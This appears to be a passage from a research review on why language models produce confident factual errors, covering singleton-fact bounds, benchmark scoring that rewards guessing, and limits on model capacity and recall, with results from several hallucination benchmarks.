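If people ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it, the minimum error rate of a calibrated base model falls from about 7.5% to 2.0% over this range. That supports the optimistic view, although halving the rate takes about 36 times as much text. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the exponent. Ten times as much text would multiply the rate by 0.32 with an exponent of 2, but by 0.90 with an exponent of 1.05.

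If a tester instead picks facts at random from the text, giving each the same chance, about four in five will have a single mention at every size in the table. Kalai and Vempala use this property of power laws to explain why even a text covering the whole web would still contain facts with one mention. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience favour difficult questions, which are closer to this tester's than to the average user's. Error rates on these benchmarks could therefore stay high while errors in everyday use become rarer.

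Kalai and colleagues define the bound as the number of facts that appear exactly once in training divided by the number of training examples, which gives the much smaller figures in the last column. The 81% is easy to confuse with these figures because they also describe the bound informally as the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once.

The calculation assumes that new text comes from the same distribution as the old. Suppose instead that the developer starts with the billion mentions and adds a digitised archive of parish registers containing 100 million more, each of a birthday found nowhere else. There are now 119.73 million singletons among 1.1 billion mentions, so the singleton rate rises from 2.0% to 10.9%.

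This doesn't make the model worse at the questions it could answer before. But about an eleventh of the birthdays a calibrated base model states will now be for people of the kind found in parish registers, and nearly all of those will be false. Whether users see more falsehoods depends on whether they ask about such people. The model has also learned 100 million birthdays from the archive, if it can retain them. New sources can therefore add both knowledge and chances for error.

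### Errors later in a reply

The theory concerns single statements, whereas Chakrabarti examined long replies from 11 models in the Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, using biographies, open-ended questions and subjects taken from real chatbot conversations. A version of Claude with web search judged whether each claim had support. The main finding was that larger models started their replies more accurately, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the replies went on.

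The table gives Qwen 3's results on the open-ended questions. Chakrabarti reports the rate of unsupported claims at the start of the reply, the relative rise by the end, and the average for the whole reply. The rate at the end and the rise in points follow from the first two figures, and are approximate because those figures come from different statistical models.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in points | Unsupported in whole reply |
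|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 | 48% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 | 41% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 | 35% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 | 31% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 | 25% |

The relative rise in the error rate from the start of a reply to the end is about eleven times larger for the largest model than for the smallest. Much of that difference arises because larger models start with a lower error rate, and adding 17 points to 11% is a far bigger relative change than adding 9 points to 63%. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the rise in points shows no clear trend. Bigger models make a larger share of their errors late in the reply, but each model still has a lower error rate than the next smaller one, even at the end.

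In the Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. The ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71 as model size increased, while the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these figures suggests that the chance of one unsupported claim following another also fell, from about 80% to 50%.

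The steeper relative rise also does not appear in every case. On biographies, the relative rise was smaller for the larger OLMo model, though with wide uncertainty. On subjects from real conversations, 37% of claims from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model were supported overall, compared with 42% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Human readers have not yet checked these results.

One experiment suggests that more facts alone would not remove errors late in a reply. Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one being tested and, once a reply began to go wrong, reduced the probability of words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, even though the models' average disagreement did not change. The result points to a problem in how models continue from their own mistakes. The reduction is an upper limit on what such a correction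 could achieve, because the method requires a better model.

### From the wrong subject to the wrong detail

A model can also describe the wrong person altogether, or describe the right person but get a detail wrong. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures in *KGHaluBench*. They drew subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked models for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

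Software first compared each reply with a description of the subject. If the two were similar enough, it checked the three details. The researchers ran this test on 25 models, ten times each with 150 questions. About 55% of attempted replies from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check, compared with about 12% from the larger proprietary models. The share of wrong details was about 52% for the smaller models and about 27% for the larger ones.

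Failures to recognise the subject fell by more than three quarters, while errors of detail fell by about half. Among the stronger models, about 40% of the replies that reached the second check had exactly one wrong detail. The paper's other figures imply that this share was about 34% for the smaller models, and that the share with two or three wrong details fell from 53% for the smaller models to 19% for the stronger ones. A reply with only one wrong detail is more useful, but the mistake may be easier to miss.

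The comparison probably understates how much the stronger models improved on details. The software checked details only for subjects that a model had recognised. The stronger models recognised more subjects, presumably including more obscure ones, so their details were probably harder to get right.

The scoring also counts an omitted detail as wrong, so some of these "hallucinations" are not false statements. The automatic checks agreed with human judges 79% of the time on the subject and 88% on the details. This much disagreement matters for small differences between models, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 55% to 12%.

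### Plausible things that do not exist

Questions about invented things test whether a model responds to a lack of information by abstaining. More ordinary text can supply the answer to a question about a rare fact, but not a correct date for an event that never happened.

*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". The researchers built them by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some questions assumed that an invented event, creative work or place existed and asked where it was located. Qwen 3 answered these instead of abstaining 33% of the time with 1.7 billion parameters, 16% with 14 billion and 43% with 32 billion. When the researchers asked directly whether the thing existed, the rates were 14%, 3.5% and 8%.

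The results on invented entities and terms are stronger evidence for a shift than the studies of long replies, because the error rate itself rose, but they are also less consistent. On questions about the location of invented entities, the share that Google's models answered fell from 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 22% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, then rose to 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. On questions about the meaning of invented terms, it rose with each version, from 33% to 37% to 42%.

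The results seem relevant to rare facts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real concepts and at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. But some models that did well were cautious in general, and abstained more often on real concepts too. The scoring can also overcount or undercount hallucinations. It counts a reply as a hallucination if the model silently answers about a similar real thing, but it misses falsehoods inside abstentions, which the researchers found in 17% of a sample of 64.

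The same problem arises in practical programming tasks. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 models on 270 requests that nobody could fulfil and 91 similar but solvable ones. Some of the impossible requests contradicted a theorem or contained conflicting requirements. Others named nonexistent software, including packages for npm and crates.io, the public libraries from which JavaScript and Rust programmers install ready-made code. The table shows how often models of different sizes wrote code or made claims that had no basis.

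| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, accepted every invented npm and Rust package as real. For one called dotenv-vault-lite, it gave installation instructions, settings and a security tip. Such replies are dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name for programmers to install. Across all the models, two thirds of the hallucinations came without any caveat.

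The larger models made fewer errors in every column, but their errors fell much less for invented names than for theoretical impossibilities. A plausible explanation is that textbooks and forums repeatedly explain why certain algorithms are impossible, while almost nobody writes that a particular package does not exist. Models also caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, which suggests that they notice an odd spelling more readily than a nonexistent package.

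The trend for nonexistent software is statistically weak (p = 0.059), and the five largest models ran at full numerical precision while the smaller ones ran in compressed form. The wording of the request also mattered, as requests for internal documentation produced unfounded replies 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was a clear exception among the large models. It went wrong on only 31% of the requests for nonexistent software, although it sometimes used up its text allowance on reasoning and never answered.

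### Why these results say little about data alone

The main objection to this evidence is that it compares models of different sizes or from different companies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding text. The best-controlled comparison in the code study is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which share a family and a training recipe. Both went wrong on 46% of the impossible requests, and on about 80% of those for nonexistent software. This suggests that size alone did little to reduce those errors, but it doesn't show what more text would have done. None of these four studies trained a model of fixed size on increasing amounts of text and tracked where its errors occurred.

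Total errors also fell in most of the comparisons. Larger Qwen 3 models made fewer unsupported claims in long replies to open-ended questions, and the stronger models in *KGHaluBench* did better on both subjects and details. Coding models in the smallest size group went wrong on 77% of impossible requests, compared with 40% for those in the largest. In these cases, errors "moved" in the sense that some kinds declined more slowly than others. Only *PhantomBench* found a marked increase, and it compared a handful of models whose post-training may have differed.

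The experiments can't test the statistical bound either, because the bound concerns calibrated base models and these studies tested assistants that could have abstained. Two small models tested by Robertson and colleagues show how much this matters. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion each recognised the subject in 38.8% of all questions. Llama abstained on 31% of the questions and described the wrong thing on 30%, while Gemma abstained on under 3% and described the wrong thing on 59%.

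## The case that scoring rules decide whether a model guesses

The third view of confident falsehoods holds that differences in abstention, such as the one between Llama and Gemma, matter most. A gap in a model's knowledge becomes a falsehood only if the model answers anyway, and whether it does depends on what developers reward in training and testing. Kalai and colleagues, who make the best-known case for this view, compare models to students who guess on an exam because a blank answer earns no points.

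### When a guess pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with some chance of success has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses on 3,650 such questions would score 10 points on average instead of zero.

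Suppose the tester deducts L points for each error. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than t = L ÷ (1 + L). The table gives the average score for answering at four penalties. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | p = 30% | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
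| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A tester can create the same incentive without deductions by giving t points for an abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, an answer is worth giving only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The penalty also changes how extra training data affects the number of errors. Suppose more text raises a model's chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly from 60% to 80%. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the best policy is to answer all of them both before and after, so errors fall from 40 to 20. With L = 3, the best policy is to abstain on all of them before and answer all of them after, so errors rise from 0 to 20, although the model has become more useful.

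### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

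The survey is good evidence about the headline benchmarks of mid-2025, but several of them have little to do with recalling facts. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. The survey can't show whether a habit of guessing on such tasks carries over to questions about birthdays. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the survey's criticism of eight benchmarks, all among the ten that Kalai and colleagues had already listed.

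### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. They first asked the questions alone, then added an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
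| o4-mini, with instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models received only the question, a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors as the other model. OpenAI's earlier figures, which Kalai and colleagues use in the company's plain-language account, show the same pattern. In those figures, o4-mini had an accuracy of 24% and an error rate of 75%, compared with 22% and 26% for the other model.

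One added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21% to 77%, with no change to its training data or parameters. A model's stored knowledge therefore doesn't determine its error rate.

GPT-5-mini had also chosen its abstentions fairly well. The instruction made it answer an extra 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the extra questions right, compared with 43% of those it had answered without the instruction. But even without the instruction, it gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it would have scored below zero with L = 1.

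### Four models and a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state how the tester will score errors and abstentions. They tested these on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using every SimpleQA question at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompts expressed each penalty as the equivalent reward for abstaining.

In a test of a simple way to reduce hallucinations, the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

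Each cell in the table shows the result without this check, followed by the result with it. The error rates are each model's accuracy minus its published score at a hidden penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Error rate, question alone | Score, stated L = 0 | Score, stated L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
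| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On ordinary questions, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

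A hidden penalty of 1 would also favour the check, but stating the penalty lets one model do well under every rule, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose a single level of caution for all tests.

The result at L = 0 is weaker than it looks. Because abstaining earns no points there, the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points therefore come from having a second attempt. The researchers also didn't train any model with open rubrics, so their experiment shows which procedure a developer would prefer under each rule, but not whether new rules would lead to models that hallucinate less.

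Without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at L = 3, or fewer than 90% at L = 9. On ordinary questions, about 72% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were right. If it had answered the same way at the higher penalties, it would have scored 0.71 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.13 and 0.71 − 9 × 0.28 = −1.81.

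The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. SimpleQA's difficulty doesn't explain the negative averages, because a model that judged its chances well and acted on that judgment would abstain on hard questions and not average below zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute the scores to overconfidence, but a model may instead estimate its chances reasonably well and not apply the threshold to them.

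### Whether scoring causes guessing or only favours it

In OpenAI's plain-language account, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Base models already guess, for the statistical reasons behind the minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues use scoring to explain why guessing survives later training. Developers try many datasets, architectures and algorithms and keep whatever raises benchmark scores, so they may discard a method that makes a model more cautious. Scoring could also encourage guessing directly if reinforcement learning rewards an abstention no more than an error.

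The experiments demonstrate the incentive but test neither route. They don't show that any developer rejected a cautious model for its low accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on ordinary SimpleQA questions, which is evidence that the incentive isn't decisive.

### Whether models respond to a penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that stating a penalty had much less effect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, they told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for an error. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering almost every question, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

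Wang and colleagues then stopped letting the models decide whether to answer, and accepted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models they list, but every score stayed below zero. The models had therefore made poor use of their stated confidence, and that confidence was also too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from its actual accuracy by 84 percentage points on average.

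*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering abstention as an option. The main tests used 12 checkpoints of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

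In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer with its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. When models abstain more after a change of prompt, they may therefore be responding to the wording without weighing the penalty.

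These results give less reason to hope that a sentence about scoring is enough to make a model cautious when it should be. They don't contradict the four-model experiment outright, because Moon's models were small and many of those Wang and colleagues tested were the cheaper versions in their families.

### Questions on which a model is wrong but sure

A threshold works only if the model's estimate of its own chances is roughly right. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to a set of answers of which only 60% are right. It will answer even at L = 9 and lose an average of 3 points per question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that a scoring rule supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model estimates its probability of success accurately.

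The consistency check gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. About a third of the errors by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 remained after the check, and about two thirds of those by Claude Opus 4.5. In most of these cases the model presumably gave the same wrong answer twice. Two random guesses at an unknown birthday would match only one time in 365, so the theory of arbitrary facts doesn't explain these errors. The model may have learned a false claim, or confused two people. More attempts would probably have exposed some of these errors, so the figures overstate the share that no threshold could remove.

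Recalibration can help, within limits. Moon used questions with known answers to convert each model's self-assessment into a more realistic probability, then applied the confidence threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 50%, this scored higher than the "I abstain" instruction for all 12 checkpoints. But when the conversion was fitted on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which covers rarer facts, the method scored lower at a 75% threshold than abstaining on every question. A correction fitted to well-known facts may therefore fail on rarer ones.

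Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a language model can only continue text, that its probabilities reflect patterns of words instead of knowledge, and that it can't detect when its output is no longer factual. In their view, rewards change the style of its output but can't give it grounds for abstaining. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those it can't confirm.

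Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Kalai and colleagues, since they also trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining. The stronger claim, that a model has no usable signal of its own ignorance, conflicts with GPT-5-mini's results, because it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. A model can also learn when to abstain, since an abstention is text like any other answer. The weaker claim, that the signal is unreliable, fits the evidence well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* takes the middle position that limits on models and data cause some hallucinations and scoring makes them more frequent.

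### Evaluations that penalise errors

Jackson and colleagues cite the argument about guessing as a reason for the error penalty in AA-Omniscience. The instructions they give models don't state how large the penalty is, so the test's rubric is only partly open. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even leading models scored barely above zero when the test launched.

Penalizing errors changes how models rank. In an April 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but ranked third on the index that subtracts points for errors.

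Google's models show how far errors can fall without a gain in accuracy. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the later model had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, so it answered about 8% of all questions wrongly. This supports the view that abstention can matter more than additional knowledge, although it doesn't show that the benchmark prompted the change.

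Which model looks better still depends on the penalty. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and about 19% incorrectly. Its accuracy was 13 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, but at L = 1 the two were almost level, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 43 and Gemini 4 Argon 42. If neither model had changed its answers at L = 3, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 6 and Gemini 4 Argon about 26.

A prominent ranking now also penalizes errors, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its Intelligence Index on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% on one minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of non-correct replies that are wrong answers. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, an extra guess raises the index only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right. But another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that still scores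 replies only as right or wrong.

In December 2026, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 4%, according to Artificial Analysis. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%. Kalai and colleagues had argued that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits, because a model that has learned no Māori can decline questions in Māori. However, a model can also get a low rate by abstaining on nearly everything. Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. With a penalty of only 1 for a wrong answer, a model that accurate can guess at many of the facts it lacks and still come first.

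## Whether missing data, model capacity or failed recall limits accuracy

Scoring rules can explain why a model guesses, but not why it can't give the right answer. The training text may have mentioned the fact too rarely or not at all. The model may have been too small to retain it. It may also have stored the fact but failed to recall it when asked. Text about new facts helps only with the first problem, so the optimistic view depends on how many errors that problem causes.

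### How many facts fit in a model

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question, and log₂ n bits record a choice among n equally likely options. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) applies this measure to biographies of invented people. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits. Adding the person's gender, birthplace, university, field of study and employer brings the total to 47.6 bits.

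The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies, then used the models' predictions to calculate how many bits they had stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The table converts these rates into numbers of biographies. These numbers leave out the space that names take up and rely on the rates holding for models larger than those tested.

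| Parameters | Biographies stored, 1,000 exposures each | Biographies stored, 100 exposures each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 42 million | 21 million |
| 7 billion | 294 million | 147 million |
| 70 billion | 2.9 billion | 1.5 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though they had only a rough idea of how much knowledge those texts contain.

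Later estimates vary with the training material. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. They estimated capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter by measuring how much the models shortened a description of the strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on random labels and got about 0.8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits is probably the most relevant to factual questions, because they also checked that their models could answer questions about the people after fine-tuning, which is a harder test than reproducing a random string.

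All these figures come from unusually clean training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as many tokens of "junk", the models stored only a twentieth as much of the useful material at 100 exposures per fact as they did without junk. At that rate, the model with 1 billion parameters would hold about 1 million biographies instead of 21 million. Increasing the exposures to 1,000 per useful fact brought storage back to about three quarters of the junk-free level at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token also helped, cutting the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers compare this marker to a web domain such as wikipedia.org at the start of a paragraph, which a model can learn to associate with useful facts.

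### When the text contains more than the model can store

Suppose a developer trains the 1-billion-parameter model on 84 million biographies, twice as many as it can hold. It could store all 47.6 bits for half the people, or about 24 bits for each person. The difference affects falsehoods because a partly stored birthday still narrows down the date enough to make a wrong answer look plausible.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, proved a limit for this situation. They considered arbitrary facts that all appear in training, and a model that accepts a claim as true when its score passes some threshold. Converted into bits, their result is

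share of false claims accepted ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α)) ÷ α)

where R is the number of bits stored per fact and α is the share of true claims that the model accepts. The term h(α) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability α, which is 0 bits when α is 1 and 1 bit when α is one half. The formula applies when true claims are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones, so it is only approximate for birthdays.

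If a model stores 5 bits about each person's birthday and accepts every true date, it must also accept at least 1 in 32 false ones, or about 11 wrong dates per person. If it accepts the true date for only half the people, the minimum falls to 1 in 4,096, or about one wrong date for every 11 people. A model with too little capacity can therefore avoid most falsehoods in principle, but only by giving up many correct answers. Training may not produce such a model.

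Kalai and colleagues' bound concerns facts that appear once, and it disappears if every fact recurs, but the limit on storage remains. Repetition helps only if it makes the model store more about each fact, which takes capacity that may have other uses. Xu and colleagues also show that learning general rules takes up some of the capacity available for arbitrary facts.

Experiments suggest that models don't divide their capacity evenly among the kinds of text they train on. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that models trained on biographies mixed with other text began to memorise many more biographies once either model size or the share of biographies passed a threshold. The paper compares training to packing a knapsack, because a model with limited capacity lowers its total prediction error most by storing the information that reduces error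 most per bit. A small change in the mix can therefore determine whether a small model learns a whole class of facts.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that removing training data can help a model remember more facts. Their method uses the model's prediction error during training to select text, limiting the number of facts and evening out how often each appears. A model with 110 million parameters trained on the selected parts of an annotated Wikipedia memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

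This is the clearest evidence here against the idea that more text always improves recall. But users can still ask about facts that the developer removed, and training on less text does not itself make the model more likely to abstain.

Storage is probably less of a problem for the largest models. Even after the twentyfold loss of capacity from junk data, a model with a trillion parameters would have room for about a billion biographies. If such a model lacks a simple fact, the cause is more likely too few exposures to the fact in training than a lack of space. Size can still help, because larger models may learn more from each exposure, as Chang and colleagues observed.

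### Models trained on a known set of facts

Researchers rarely know exactly which facts a model has seen when it is trained on ordinary text. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on a database of facts instead of prose. Each entry had a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and the name of a song. The researchers gave a model the subject and relation and counted its answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for them.

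On a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training produced fewer hallucinations. Models of a given size had to go through the data at least 20 times to get close to their lowest hallucination rate, while developers typically made only one or a few passes. To keep hallucinations about the training data to 5% or less, a model had to be about ten times larger than the size then considered the best use of computing power.

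At a fixed model size and training length, models trained on about 65 million facts gave a larger share of wrong answers than models trained on about 6.5 million. Every added entry was a new fact, whereas new documents in ordinary text usually repeat some old facts. With ten times as many facts, a model can have a higher error rate and still learn more facts in total, so the result doesn't show that the extra data was useless.

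The remaining 5% error rate probably wasn't due to a lack of capacity. At 1 bit per parameter, the largest model would have had more than 200 bits for each fact in the smaller set, far more than a birth date needs. Random sampling caused some of the errors. When the researchers made the model always choose its most probable next token, the error rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model also gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper.

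Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise hallucinations. Larger detectors worked better, but errors from larger language models were harder to detect. Some of this apparent difficulty may come from the larger models making fewer errors. The measure used combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and it tends to fall when errors become rare. For example, suppose a detector finds 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If half of all answers are wrong, 94% of its warnings will be right, but if only 5% are wrong, 46% will be. Chakrabarti later found that an automatic check missed more errors in low-uncertainty passages, which is better evidence that the errors themselves can become less obvious.

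### Facts that are stored but not recalled

The database experiments can't show whether a wrong answer comes from a fact the model never stored or one it failed to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test designed to tell the two apart. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model hasn't stored, or encoded, and a lost key is a recall failure. The test covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club).

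The researchers tested whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, usually about 100 words, and asking it to continue. In a second task, they replaced the last sentence of that text with a question. The model made eight attempts at each task, without reasoning first. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct.

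The researchers tested recall with four questions that didn't include the passage. Two asked for the item that came later in the text, such as the club, and two asked the reverse, for the band. A model counted as knowing the fact if it answered all four correctly more than half the time. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, with and without reasoning, and collected more than 4 million replies.

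The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and still failed on 11–12% with it. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of the errors by stronger models.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Recall failures became more common as size increased, reaching as much as 40% of facts when the models answered without reasoning. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because a model that has encoded only 15% of the facts can't have recall failures on more than 15%.

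GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. But when given several possible answers, models did about as well or better on the reversed questions. They had apparently stored the connection and could recognise the answer, but had trouble producing it.

The two criteria make the gap between storage and recall look wider than it would to a user. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one task, but it counts as known only if the model answers every question correctly. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of four independent questions, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. The questions in WikiProfile aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but GPT-5's 83% on questions in the original direction is closer to what a user would see. The passage might also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored, although the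 researchers tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from it.

Most of these failures were false statements. Abstentions, partly correct answers and replies that the grader couldn't assess made up less than 5% of the total. The prompts asked only for the answer, which probably discouraged the models from expressing doubt.

### Whether more text can improve recall

More data may still help when recall fails, because the way a text presents a fact affects how easily a model can use it later. Allen-Zhu and Li note that when the training text gives each biography in only one wording, a model can memorise it word for word and still be almost unable to answer questions about it. A developer could improve recall by adding new wordings of facts the model has already stored.

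*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also found a difference between storing a statement and answering questions about it. The researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, using either one repeated statement or varied examples for each. Varied examples of the later facts helped the model keep answering questions about the original one. With repeated statements, the model could stop answering those questions even though the original statement remained more probable than before training. The experiment used only 24 original facts and tested later updates to a model, not pretraining from scratch.

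### What reasoning adds

Many recent models can generate intermediate text before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking. This helps even with questions like where Oasis first played, which is surprising because there is nothing to work out. In models designed for reasoning, Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rarely viewed pages and by 11 points for popular ones.

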